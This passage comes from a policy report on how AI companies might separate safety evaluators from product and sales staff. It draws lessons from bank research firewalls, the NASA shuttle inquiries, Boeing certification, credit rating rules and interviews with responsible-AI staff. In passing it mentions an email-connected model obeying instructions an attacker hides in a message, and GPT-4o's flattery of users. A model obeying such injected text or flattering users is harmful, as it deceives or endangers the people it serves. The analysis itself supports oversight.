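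Another kind of test compares analysts' ratings with their own earnings forecasts. Analysts can use a forecast to estimate what a company's shares are worth, and a "buy" rating should mean that the shares are worth more than their price. In a study that the GAO reviewed, Barniv, Hope and colleagues examined ratings from 1993 to 2005. At first, analysts tended to give worse ratings to shares that looked cheap on their own forecasts. The relationship became less negative after a rule of October 2000 stopped companies from tipping off favoured analysts, and it turned positive after the research reforms. Both this study and a similar one by Chen and Chen assume that analysts value shares the way the researchers do.

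That test could work inside an AI company. A reviewer could check whether evaluators' release recommendations follow from the results in their own reports, even without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

### Less biased, but no clearer

Investors could reasonably have expected ratings to become more informative once analysts no longer had to please bankers. In the cheap-talk model, an adviser whose aims are closer to the listener's can send more precise messages.

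Kadan and colleagues found that after banks separated research from investment banking, positive ratings became rarer and more informative to investors, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative. Many firms also replaced their five-level rating scales with three-level ones, which limited how finely analysts could distinguish between stocks, regardless of what they knew.

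Other studies in the GAO's review gave mixed results. Two found that investors learned the same amount or less from rating changes after the reforms. A third, by Cliff, found that the market reacted more strongly to "buy" and "sell" ratings. Of three studies on whether ratings became more profitable to follow, one found that they did.

Two studies in the review looked at earnings forecasts. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that analysts had overestimated earnings before the settlement and did so less afterwards. Guan, Lu and Wong found that forecasts by investment-bank analysts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. Both results can be true, because forecasts can become less biased and less accurate at the same time. If an analyst always guesses 5% too high, readers can correct for it, but they can't do that for an analyst who is right on average and misses by 10% in either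 direction.

Staff at one investment firm told the GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better. The studies don't establish why, but analysts may have lost useful conversations with bankers, or the banks may have lost their best analysts.

### What happened to the best analysts

Analysts' pay fell sharply after the settlement cut the link between their pay and banking revenue. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), a paper from the Wharton School, cites pay records that Groysberg, Healy and Maber obtained from one major investment bank. The median analyst there earned $1,148,435 in 2001 and $647,500 in 2005, a fall of 44%. Nearly all of the difference came from bonuses. The stock market also crashed during this period, so the settlement doesn't explain the whole fall.

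Guan, Lu and Wong (2013), summarised in the Wharton paper, found that analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave this kind of work after the settlement. The increase was significantly larger among "all-stars", the analysts *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked highest in each industry. Many moved to investment firms. Banks apparently couldn't keep them by offering promotions or transfers.

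The Wharton paper then measured the effect of the departures by comparing banks' business in industries where they had lost a star with their business elsewhere, before and after. Banks that lost stars also lost market share in helping companies sell stock, especially in first-time offerings. Companies that used those banks for a first offering paid more for the capital they raised, particularly if they were hard to value. The author attributes this to worse research. Some stars may also have been good at winning business, a role the settlement was meant to end, but that wouldn't easily explain the higher cost of capital.

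An AI developer that paid its safety staff in cash instead of shares would take a similar risk. Its evaluators could get shares by moving to a product team or another developer. Those with the best outside offers might well be the ones who understood the models best.

### Leaks and ways round

Regulators looked for breaches of both barriers. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA and its predecessors carried out 791 inspections that covered the industry's research rules and found problems in 309 of them (39%). Most were minor failures of disclosure or supervision, but some firms had no working firewall between research and banking. The share of inspections with problems was about the same in 2010 (35%) as in 2005 (36%), and the number of failures fell only because there were fewer inspections.

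The settlement banks had a better record. Inspectors found problems in 8 of 36 inspections, and only 3 of these concerned the separation itself. One bank admitted that its firewall had failed to block electronic messages between bankers and analysts for nearly nine months. By then the bank had been through years of scrutiny, including a review by an independent monitor that the settlement required.

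Investor advocates also pointed out to the GAO that an analyst and a banker could avoid the firewall by talking outside the office. Two of the monitors had conceded this, but suggested in their reports that separate offices still reminded people that they weren't supposed to talk.

Pay was harder to regulate. The rules stopped banks from paying analysts for particular deals but allowed bonuses based on the whole firm's profits, and a large part of those profits could come from investment banking. Analysts knew that a negative rating might lose the bank a client and shrink their own bonus. State regulators, investors and academics raised this problem with the GAO. One consumer group concluded that only a ban on combining research and investment banking in one firm would remove the conflict. Evaluators who own shares in the AI company they work for have much the same incentive.

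Inspectors also provide the evidence on whether secrets reach traders. SEC (2012) summarised the same inspections of 19 firms that the Proskauer lawyers described. Staff who held inside information often talked informally with colleagues who could profit from it, and nobody kept a record. The inspectors did not estimate how much information leaked or how much anyone earned from it, and the lack of records left them little evidence for an estimate.

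They were especially worried about senior executives whom some firms classed as "above the wall". These executives received inside information and also managed the people who traded, sometimes with no monitoring. Among the smaller gaps, some offices that handled secrets had glass walls, and some firms failed to monitor internal chat rooms or review their compliance staff's emails.

An AI company has an above-the-wall problem by default, because its chief executive has to hear both the evaluators' findings and the sales forecast. A barrier lower down can keep a product manager from pressuring an evaluator, but the chief executive can still do so unless someone else controls the evaluator's pay and job.

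### Whether investors were fooled

The case for separating research from banking assumes that biased ratings did harm. Agrawal and Chen (2008) tested this in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter*, using 110,493 ratings from 4,089 analysts between 1994 and 2003. They measured each analyst's conflict of interest by the share of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking, and used trading commissions for a second measure.

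Using a firm's overall mix of revenue avoids a weakness in studies of affiliated analysts. A company may prefer a bank whose analyst already likes the company's shares, and that analyst would then look biased without having come under any pressure. A firm's overall revenue mix doesn't depend on one analyst's opinion of one company.

Agrawal and Chen found that analysts with greater conflicts of interest gave more positive ratings, and that banking conflicts had a stronger effect during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. They then examined whether investors allowed for this bias. If investors did, an upgrade from a conflicted analyst should move the share price less than an upgrade from another analyst. A downgrade should move it more, because the conflicted analyst had criticised a company despite having reasons not to.

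Prices followed the second pattern, even during the bubble. A year after a rating change, the shares' performance was not systematically related to the size of the conflict, which suggests that analysts were biased but investors had already allowed for it when the rating changed.

Some investors could still have lost money, because share prices reflect the decisions of those who trade most actively, and others may be more trusting. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, whose work the GAO also cites, found that wealth moved from individual investors to institutions such as funds during the periods in which analysts at settlement banks had allegedly issued biased ratings. Investors who learn to doubt a "buy" rating also still don't find out what the analyst would otherwise have written.

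Executives at an AI company could discount their evaluators' verdicts in the same way. If they knew that the evaluators gained from launches, they should take a warning very seriously and put less trust in an assurance that a model is safe. The company's customers are in a worse position, because they rarely see the internal verdict and have no market price from which to infer how better-informed people judged it.

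### Why no study isolates the barrier

The reforms came within less than two years, during a market crash. The SEC approved the first industry rules on research in May 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same year. In February 2003 the SEC adopted a rule requiring analysts to certify that their reports expressed their own views. The settlement followed in April and stricter industry rules in July. Over this period, analysts faced new rules on contact, pay, supervision and disclosure, and twelve of the largest firms became involved in a public scandal.

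Barber and colleagues found that the share of "buy" ratings fell steadily from the middle of 2000, almost two years before the first of these rules. By June 2003, two months after the settlement, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" ratings had dropped from its peak of 35 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Falling share prices probably explain much of the decline, but ratings fell more steeply at the settlement banks than elsewhere once the first industry rule was in place.

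The comparison by Corwin and colleagues controls fairly well for the crash, which hit sanctioned and unsanctioned banks alike, but it can't separate the effects of the settlement's different parts. Sanctioned banks paid large fines, received bad publicity, hired monitors and had to follow stricter rules than their competitors on analysts' pay and their contact with bankers. Corwin and colleagues' explanation is that these banks now had more to lose from biased research. If they are right, a large enough fine might have achieved much of the 81% without a firewall.

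The regulators also chose those banks because of what investigators had found there. Conduct that is unusually bad in one period often improves in the next, even if nobody intervenes. This seems unlikely to explain a fall as large as 81%, but it could have contributed to it.

The end of the settlement offers a better test of the barrier on contact. The former settlement banks no longer have to chaperone conversations between analysts and bankers, but Rule 2241 still forbids bankers to influence analysts' pay, and no new fine or scandal complicates the comparison. If affiliated analysts at these banks become more optimistic relative to those elsewhere, blocking contact was probably useful. If nothing changes, the rules on pay and supervision may be enough, or the culture that formed after 2003 may have outlasted the chaperoning requirement. The test would need several years of ratings, and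 FINRA could spoil it by changing Rule 2241 in the meantime.

### Where AI companies differ

Blocking contact between teams does less harm at a bank than it would at an AI company. An analyst who thinks a company is badly run doesn't have to help fix it, but an evaluator who finds that a model helps people attack computer networks needs to explain the weakness to the engineers, probably several times, while they try to repair it. If every such conversation needed a compliance officer, repairs would take longer. Rules on pay, budgets, supervision and retaliation don't cause this delay, and they transfer to AI companies more easily.

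FINRA also examines banks' records, fines them and makes analysts pass qualifying exams. AI developers face no comparable routine inspections of the barrier between safety and sales staff. Without them, a company might not notice for months that a barrier had failed, or might notice and say nothing.

Researchers could measure bias among analysts because many analysts rate the same shares, using a few standard categories. Corwin and colleagues needed many ratings of each share to calculate a median. An unreleased AI model usually has one team of evaluators with full access, so there are seldom enough other evaluators to compare them with. The team's conclusions may also run to dozens of pages without giving a rating.

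The most important difference is that later share prices show how good an analyst's advice was. Even so, Agrawal and Chen note that a rating is harder to judge than a forecast of next quarter's earnings, which the company's results soon confirm or refute. In a companion paper, they found that conflicts of interest seemed to distort analysts' long-term growth projections but not their short-term forecasts. This fits the idea that analysts are more careful when readers will soon know whether they were right.

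A safety verdict is more like the long-term projection. If a company withholds a model, nobody learns what the public would have done with it. If evaluators call a model safe when it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 99% chance that the release will go well and their record will look the same as if they had been right.

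## What inquiries at NASA, Boeing and the credit rating agencies found

When a wrong safety verdict ends in disaster, investigators can read emails and question witnesses to learn what the safety staff knew, who paid them and who could overrule them. The fullest such inquiries concern the loss of two NASA space shuttles. Investigators blamed both the safety staff's dependence on the people they were checking and the distance between the two groups, so the findings can be used to argue for or against information barriers at AI companies.

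### Who paid the shuttle's safety staff

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Engineers learned of the strike the next day, and some of them wanted military photographs of the wing. The managers running the flight turned down the idea. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

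The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam strike in explaining the accident. Safety staff worked at headquarters, at NASA's regional centres and inside the shuttle programme, which also had to keep the shuttle on schedule and within budget. The programme bought safety work from the centres, so the people checking the programme depended on it for their jobs. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on shuttle safety. The same official organised headquarters' safety review before each launch, and so had to give an independent opinion of their own work.

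Funding also limited what the safety staff could know. They couldn't run detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they had to accept the programme's engineering or argue against people who nearly always had more information. Headquarters had a formal say because its safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it had little information of its own, much like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

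The shuttle programme controlled both the technical requirements and the waivers that let a shuttle fly without meeting them. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

Safety staff attended the main meetings about the foam strike, where, by the Board's account, they listened and agreed. The engineers assessing the damage gave a 40-minute briefing, but the managers in charge of the mission heard only a three-minute summary. Worried emails from engineers at two centres never reached those managers. The managers also wanted proof that the strike was dangerous, which the engineers couldn't give without the photographs. This reverses the safety-case rule, under which missing evidence counts against going ahead.

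The Board found that safety staff relied on the programme for money, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. It also found that system safety engineering, which looks for dangers across the whole vehicle, was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the design.

### How the divisions between teams hid a danger

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, 17 years earlier. On a cold morning in January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly overridden their engineers and kept the problem from their superiors.

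The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation after studying the inquiry's archive of more than 200,000 documents. She argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not hidden the seal problem. Earlier flights had come back with damaged boosters. Each time, engineers and managers together found a cause, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again, so the next case of damage looked normal.

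She then asked why nobody outside the group had stepped in, and attributed this to "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's structure and its relations with its regulators prevent people from knowing what goes on inside it. When an organisation divides work between units, knowledge of each task stays with the unit that does it, and physical distance and specialist language make it harder for anyone else to follow. Rules that require more sharing can backfire, because the paperwork piles up unread and a summary short enough to read leaves things out.

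Before each shuttle flight, NASA held a series of review meetings that brought the whole organisation together, and people from outside each working group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could only challenge what the group showed them.

The same thing happened the night before the launch, when 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. Engineers at Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, recommended a delay. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer and came back in favour of launching. People at the other sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting NASA to call off the launch. The Board later noted that no safety staff took part, because nobody had thought to call them.

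After the Challenger accident, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear link between damage and cold. NASA and its contractor had the data before the accident but had not put them together.

An AI company could create this kind of secrecy without a rule against sharing information. Suppose its evaluators work in a separate department and learn about changes to a model from the training team's summary. They can question everything in the summary but won't think to ask about a change it leaves out. A formal barrier would add to a problem large organisations already have.

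Independence alone doesn't ensure that safety reviewers learn about problems. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that an outside safety panel had the independence that NASA's own safety staff lacked, but it inspected NASA only occasionally. Neither group heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. An earlier study, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, found that the autonomy of NASA and its contractors made it harder for safety regulators to discover and investigate hazards.

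The Columbia inquiry's findings closely match Vaughan's, but they don't independently confirm them. She worked on the Board's staff and, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. The evidence about Columbia was new, but she had already developed the theory for Challenger.

### An authority with its own money

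Before the Columbia accident, the presidential commission on Challenger had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. NASA therefore never really had an independent safety office, so the Columbia accident isn't evidence that such offices fail.

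The Columbia Board looked for a better model in organisations with good safety records. One was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the people who set technical requirements and grant waivers are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, but they stay close to the engineering. Senior headquarters staff regularly rotate through field posts, and the engineers who set the requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate department. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has compared AI companies with nuclear plants.

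The Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It has its own laboratories and no schedule or budget targets, and it follows each rocket from design until after the flight. Air Force launches under this system failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing and don't adjust for differences between the rockets, so they are weaker evidence for the system than the gap suggests.

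The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, grant all waivers to them and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also run the hazard reporting system and decide which events counted as anomalies. This would have taken money and power away from the programme and given the safety side more information.

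SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, then head of NASA, called this one of the Board's most difficult organisational recommendations. He chose Walter Cantrell to set up the authority. Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, had briefed the Board on the Navy's submarine safety programme. According to Vaughan, NASA had earlier heard that the Board would propose a new safety centre and rushed to design one before it knew the details, then found that its design was not what the Board wanted.

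The authority first consisted of named experts, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for an engineering discipline. Headquarters paid for their work, and they didn't report to programme managers. In 2006 O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the engineering departments that already did the technical work. Funding remained separate, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a later guide, states that everyone who holds this authority is funded independently of any programme or project.

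In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin describes separate chains of command for programmes and technical staff, which meet only at the top of NASA. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were safe, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office checked the manager's compliance. This resembles the three lines model that companies use to divide risk work.

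Griffin cites a 2006 shuttle flight as an example of the system working. Programme leaders decided to launch, and the technical side appealed because it feared that more foam would come off the tank. Nobody below Griffin could settle the dispute, so it went to him, and the launch went ahead. The crew returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the decision was right, because the crews of all 87 flights between Challenger and Columbia also returned safely. The system guaranteed that objectors would be heard, but by someone who was also responsible for the schedule, as the chief executive of an AI company would be.

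Any such reorganisation also has drawbacks. Before Columbia's last flight, the contractor Boeing had moved responsibility for predicting debris damage from California to Houston, and many experienced engineers had declined to relocate. NASA had predicted that the move would increase risk. The Houston engineers used a computer model to assess a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model could handle, and nobody asked the California team for help. An AI company that moves its evaluators in either direction could similarly lose the people who can recognise a meaningless test result.

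### Boeing employees who certify for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises aircraft manufacturers to select employees who do part of the safety certification work on its behalf. One of these employees might review test results, decide whether a design meets the FAA's rules and approve it. The manufacturer still pays the employee, who works alongside the people whose designs need approval. The arrangement gives the FAA checks by people who know the aircraft well. The practice is nearly universal in manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

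In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators tied both crashes to MCAS, an automatic flight-control system that was new to the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) has a chapter on production pressure, which covers a countdown clock, the assembly line and a 2016 survey on undue pressure. A survey can show how many employees felt pressure, but it can't identify which approvals they would have refused without that pressure.

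According to a House committee letter of July 2020, the FAA had notified Boeing of two investigations into the delegated certification programme, one in June 2019 and the other in March 2020. Bloomberg had reported that both concerned undue pressure.

The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own inspectors in Boeing's favour. Boeing couldn't dismiss the inspectors or cut their pay, because they worked for the government. But the FAA depended on Boeing for information, and the committee accused the company of a "culture of concealment". The inspectors were more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the company's work, but they knew less.

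Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which left the delegated certifiers inside the manufacturers but gave them more protection. Supervisors at makers of large aircraft may not interfere with the certifiers' work, and interference includes harassment, threats and conflicting duties. The FAA must approve new certifiers. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may stop a certifier from talking to FAA staff.

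That last provision is close to the opposite of an information barrier. An AI company could similarly let its evaluators speak directly to a government testing body without asking a manager first. The ban on conflicting duties fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people neglect safety work when they have better-rewarded work to do.

### Credit ratings and the people who sell them

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, or issuer, usually chooses the agency and pays the fee, so it can go to another agency if it expects a low rating. Before 2008 this mattered most for mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. The issuer divides these claims into layers, and the lower layers absorb the first losses. The agency decides how large the lower layers must be for the layer above them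 to get the top rating.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pool contains $500 million of loans. One agency wants a cushion of 8%, and a rival will accept 5%. The issuer can sell an extra $15 million of the pool with the top rating by choosing the rival. If investors in the lower layers want two percentage points more interest, the choice saves the issuer $300,000 a year. An analyst who insists on 8% may be right and still lose the agency this deal and the issuer's next one. Many top-rated securities suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis.

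In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress stated that credit rating agencies' conflicts of interest needed careful monitoring and told the SEC to stop sales considerations from influencing ratings. Bond Case Briefs' *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC* (2022) explains that the SEC responded by requiring agencies to separate business development from analysis. The rule bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine it also took part in sales or marketing, or was influenced by sales considerations, though issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

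The SEC's later enforcement cases show several ways the separation failed. In July 2017 an issuer hired S&P Global Ratings to rate a security backed by unusually large home loans. S&P hadn't rated a deal of that type for more than two years, and its commercial staff saw this one as very good for the business, according to NYU Law's case summary, *S&P Global Ratings*. The SEC (2022) found that over five days that August, commercial staff repeatedly tried to pressure the analysts working on the rating.

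According to the SEC's order, an agency breaks the rule even if the pressure has no effect on the rating, so regulators don't have to prove that the rating was wrong or work out what the analysts would have decided without the pressure. A similar rule might suit AI companies, whose safety verdicts are at least as hard to prove wrong as credit ratings. A sales manager's message asking an evaluator to soften a finding would break such a rule whether or not the finding changed.

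The SEC found that Morningstar's rating business had sometimes used its analysts to help win business, and that for more than a year it had lacked adequate written procedures for keeping rating and sales work separate. At Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, the founder and sole owner both helped determine a client's rating and took part in sales to that client, according to the SEC's order. A barrier between departments can't separate two jobs done by the same person, and the founder of a young AI company may well do both commercial and safety work.

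The SEC also found that S&P employees, including senior ones, had discussed ratings by text message and WhatsApp since at least January 2020, and that the firm hadn't kept the messages. Without them, neither S&P nor the SEC could fully check whether sales staff had pressured analysts. These are individual enforcement cases, so unlike FINRA's inspections of banks, they don't show how often the separation between sales staff and analysts fails.

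### Dependence and isolation

Isolating reviewers causes harm when the people they are separated from hold the evidence they need. The shuttle's safety staff needed to know what the programme's engineers knew, and the FAA needed to know what Boeing knew. Rating analysts need to know about the loans in a mortgage security, but the sales team can tell them little about those loans that they couldn't learn from the issuer. The rating cases contain no complaint that analysts were too cut off from sales staff.

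An AI company's sales staff resemble a rating agency's, although they also know how customers use the model. Its training engineers resemble the shuttle programme's engineers, because they know what changed in the latest version and which problems they have already explained away. A rule modelled on the credit rating rule could limit the sales staff's influence over evaluators with fairly little downside. Applying it to the training engineers would reproduce the separation that the Columbia Board criticised.

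The remedies differ in a similar way. Only the credit rating rule is meant to keep two groups apart. NASA gave its technical staff their own funding and reporting line to the agency's leadership, and the 2020 aviation law protects certifiers' appointments and their contact with the FAA. Both measures provide structural independence without keeping engineering information from the people who check safety.

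### Judging an organisation by its disasters

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Although the Columbia Board was also looking for causes of an accident it knew had happened, it tried to allow for this. It rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the shuttle launches to Russian roulette, because NASA's staff had considered each launch separately and had not seen themselves as gambling with lives. It also acknowledged that engineers were getting mixed signals because flights without damage had followed flights with damage.

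Inquiries also rarely examine organisations that had the same faults but escaped disaster. Any large organisation has some teams that depend on each other for money and others that hardly talk, so an investigator who looks for dependence and isolation after an accident will probably find both. The Board's comparison with the Navy helps a little, but the Board picked the Navy's programmes for their success, and the Navy had lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s.

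The other investigations have different weaknesses. The House committee's majority-party staff wrote the Boeing report. Egan-Jones and its founder settled their case, so no court tested the SEC's findings against them.

It is just as hard to tell whether a reform worked. Vaughan points out that after a second accident, people overlook any mistakes that the reforms following the first one prevented. The shuttle's record can't show whether the reforms after Challenger worked. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights through Columbia's last flight. If the reforms had achieved nothing and the risk had been the same on every flight, NASA would still have had about a one in five chance of completing the first 87 flights after Challenger safely.

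## What people who do safety and ethics work say about distance from product teams

Researchers have interviewed people inside technology companies about how product and safety staff deal with each other day to day. Most of the interviewees worked on what the industry calls responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Many said that product teams involved them too late and had too much power over them. The first complaint is a reason to bring the two groups closer together, while the second is a reason to keep them apart.

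### Who the researchers interviewed

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", whose jobs made them responsible for ethics across a company's products. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) presents a checklist for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems, designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies through 14 interviews and 27 workshops.

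For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. The researchers then discussed their early results with 13 small groups at a machine learning conference. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

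All four studies came out before today's frontier AI companies took their present form, and they mostly describe large, established firms with many products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. It found that companies had created more specialist jobs and made procedures such as fairness testing more routine. But more than 120 of the studies still reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The review covers the whole industry, so it too provides little evidence about frontier developers.

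### What evaluators learn from product staff

The case against separation is strongest with specific examples of what evaluators would no longer learn from product teams. Suppose a company is about to sell a model as an office assistant. The product team knows that many of the first customers will be accountants, who will paste their clients' tax records into it. An evaluator who doesn't know this might spend weeks testing whether the model helps people build weapons and never check whether it reveals one client's records to another.

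The product team also knows which tools the assistant can use. A model connected to an email account can send a harmful email rather than only draft it, and it might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an incoming message. An evaluator who tests the model without the email connection won't see either failure.

Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are running. A company might use a filter to block dangerous answers for the public but switch it off for one large customer. Tests with the filter on would then understate the assistant's risk for that customer, while tests with it off would overstate the risk for everyone else.

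Abuse reports show what people try in real life, including things testers hadn't thought of. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly build internal databases of user complaints and of failures in live use. Some work with customer service and with "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse of a product, to bring these reports into formal audits.

Product staff also know what is about to ship. If engineers add long-term memory a few days after evaluators test a product, the evaluators' report will not describe the version customers use.

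Companies already have some experience of safety advice that lacks this kind of detail. In more than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found responsible AI tools and policies too abstract to apply to real development work. Madaio, Chen and colleagues write in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose checklists and toolkits can also lack the relevance or detail that a particular team needs. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) attribute the difficulty to the harms themselves, which "remain tied to highly specific contexts".

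Madaio, Stark and colleagues describe a more serious example from aviation. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists that pilots used, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant and so missed critical steps. A series of airline crashes in the 1980s prompted a research programme on the problem. A safety team that writes launch requirements without knowing how product engineers work could get similar results, with engineers ticking boxes they consider pointless.

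### Arriving too late

Distance also affects when ethics staff get involved. They told Ali and colleagues that consultations went well when a product team was still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, teams had to rush to act on even a good suggestion before the deadline, if they could act on it at all.

*Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a more recent study, suggests why this happens to central teams. It draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, some on product teams and others on central teams serving many products. They usually followed their own team's practices in everyday work, but also dealt with company-wide rules, especially around launches and compliance reviews. A safety team that relies on such rules for contact with product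 engineers will tend to reach them near the end of development.

Some product managers may not meet the safety team at all. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about this. Five of the six who replied had not heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. That is striking, but six people are far too few to give a rate.

Distance makes problems harder to fix as well as harder to find. Some product staff tried to hand all the work on ethical concerns to the ethics staff, even though the product team had the expertise on the model. The ethics staff depended on the product teams' goodwill, so they worked out who had influence on each team, built alliances and tried not to take up too much of engineers' time.

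Frequent reorganisations unintentionally broke these relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't access knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating earlier projects. A ban on contact between evaluators and product staff would also break such relationships.

### What closeness costs

The same interviews also provide the best reply to this argument. Specialists inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to justify their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), which might have nothing to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and the time users spend on a site.

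An intern told Ali and colleagues that his company earned money from users' engagement, and that his job was to find out whether adding some friction to its AI products would make them more responsible. To persuade the company, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by restricting them. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. The managers of the space shuttle Columbia's last flight had similarly wanted proof of danger before they would act.

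Some ethics staff responded by changing their language. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and approached product teams with the message "I'm here to help you make a better product". This tactic is sensible when a fault both harms people and annoys customers, but much less useful when customers like the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery. An evaluator used to presenting every danger as a quality problem may struggle to argue against a popular feature.

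Working closely with product teams didn't guarantee that safety and ethics staff would be heard before launch. One former employee of a large technology company said that product teams were friendly but under pressure, and might reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." According to Deng and colleagues, specialists often have to work within timelines and budgets that product or model teams set. Some have had time for only superficial bias tests.

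Funding was a related problem. When a company had no budget for ethics work, staff sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay for it from their project budgets. NASA's shuttle programme had similarly paid for its safety work from its own budget.

One specialist left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He had realised that if a problem surfaced shortly before or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He had enough contact with product staff but lacked job security and someone senior enough to make the decision.

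An information barrier would solve few of these problems. Evaluators would still have to show an effect on clicks if their bonuses depended on clicks, and would still run out of time if the product team set the deadline. A barrier on contact could spare them some lobbying, but the interviewees mostly described a lack of authority, money and protection, which are mainly matters of structural independence.

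Many interviewees wanted more authority and closer contact at the same time. The people Rakova and colleagues spoke to hoped that responsible AI would become part of all the work of product teams, and most of them imagined compulsory reviews before the release of new features. Several of the conference groups also wanted a veto over AI systems, available to people at many levels of a company, that no other consideration could override. (The people who attended had chosen to come to a session on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour giving it more power.)

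### Getting the knowledge without joining the team

The argument for closeness would be weaker if evaluators could learn about the product without working for the product team, and some companies try to arrange this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia, which also develops AI models, interviews its engineering teams for a more detailed picture of a model's capabilities and possible threats. The assessors can get information from the engineers without having to report to them.

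A few people told Ali and colleagues about a more formal system, in which product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to review and approve any sensitive use. Staff who had such a system mostly liked it. It involved reviewers early, without requiring them to build relationships with the product team first.

Forms and scheduled interviews can miss important details, though, as the summaries that reached NASA's managers did. Casual conversation picks up some of these details, but it depends on trust. Ali and colleagues heard that some product staff became defensive when ethics staff raised concerns, even though the ethics staff had little power to stop anything. If a veto made engineers even more guarded, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, a company might need to give evaluators direct access to usage data, abuse reports and launch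 plans, so they don't have to rely on what engineers choose to mention.

How much distance from product teams matters probably depends on the type of risk. Whether an office assistant leaks tax records depends almost entirely on who uses it and which tools it can access. Who uses the product has little effect on whether the underlying model contains the information needed to grow a dangerous virus, although tools and safeguards still affect what a user could do with that information. The interview studies deal largely with fairness and similar problems, which vary a great deal from product to product, so they may overstate what a team testing for catastrophic capabilities would lose by working at a distance.

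### What a panel of experts recommended

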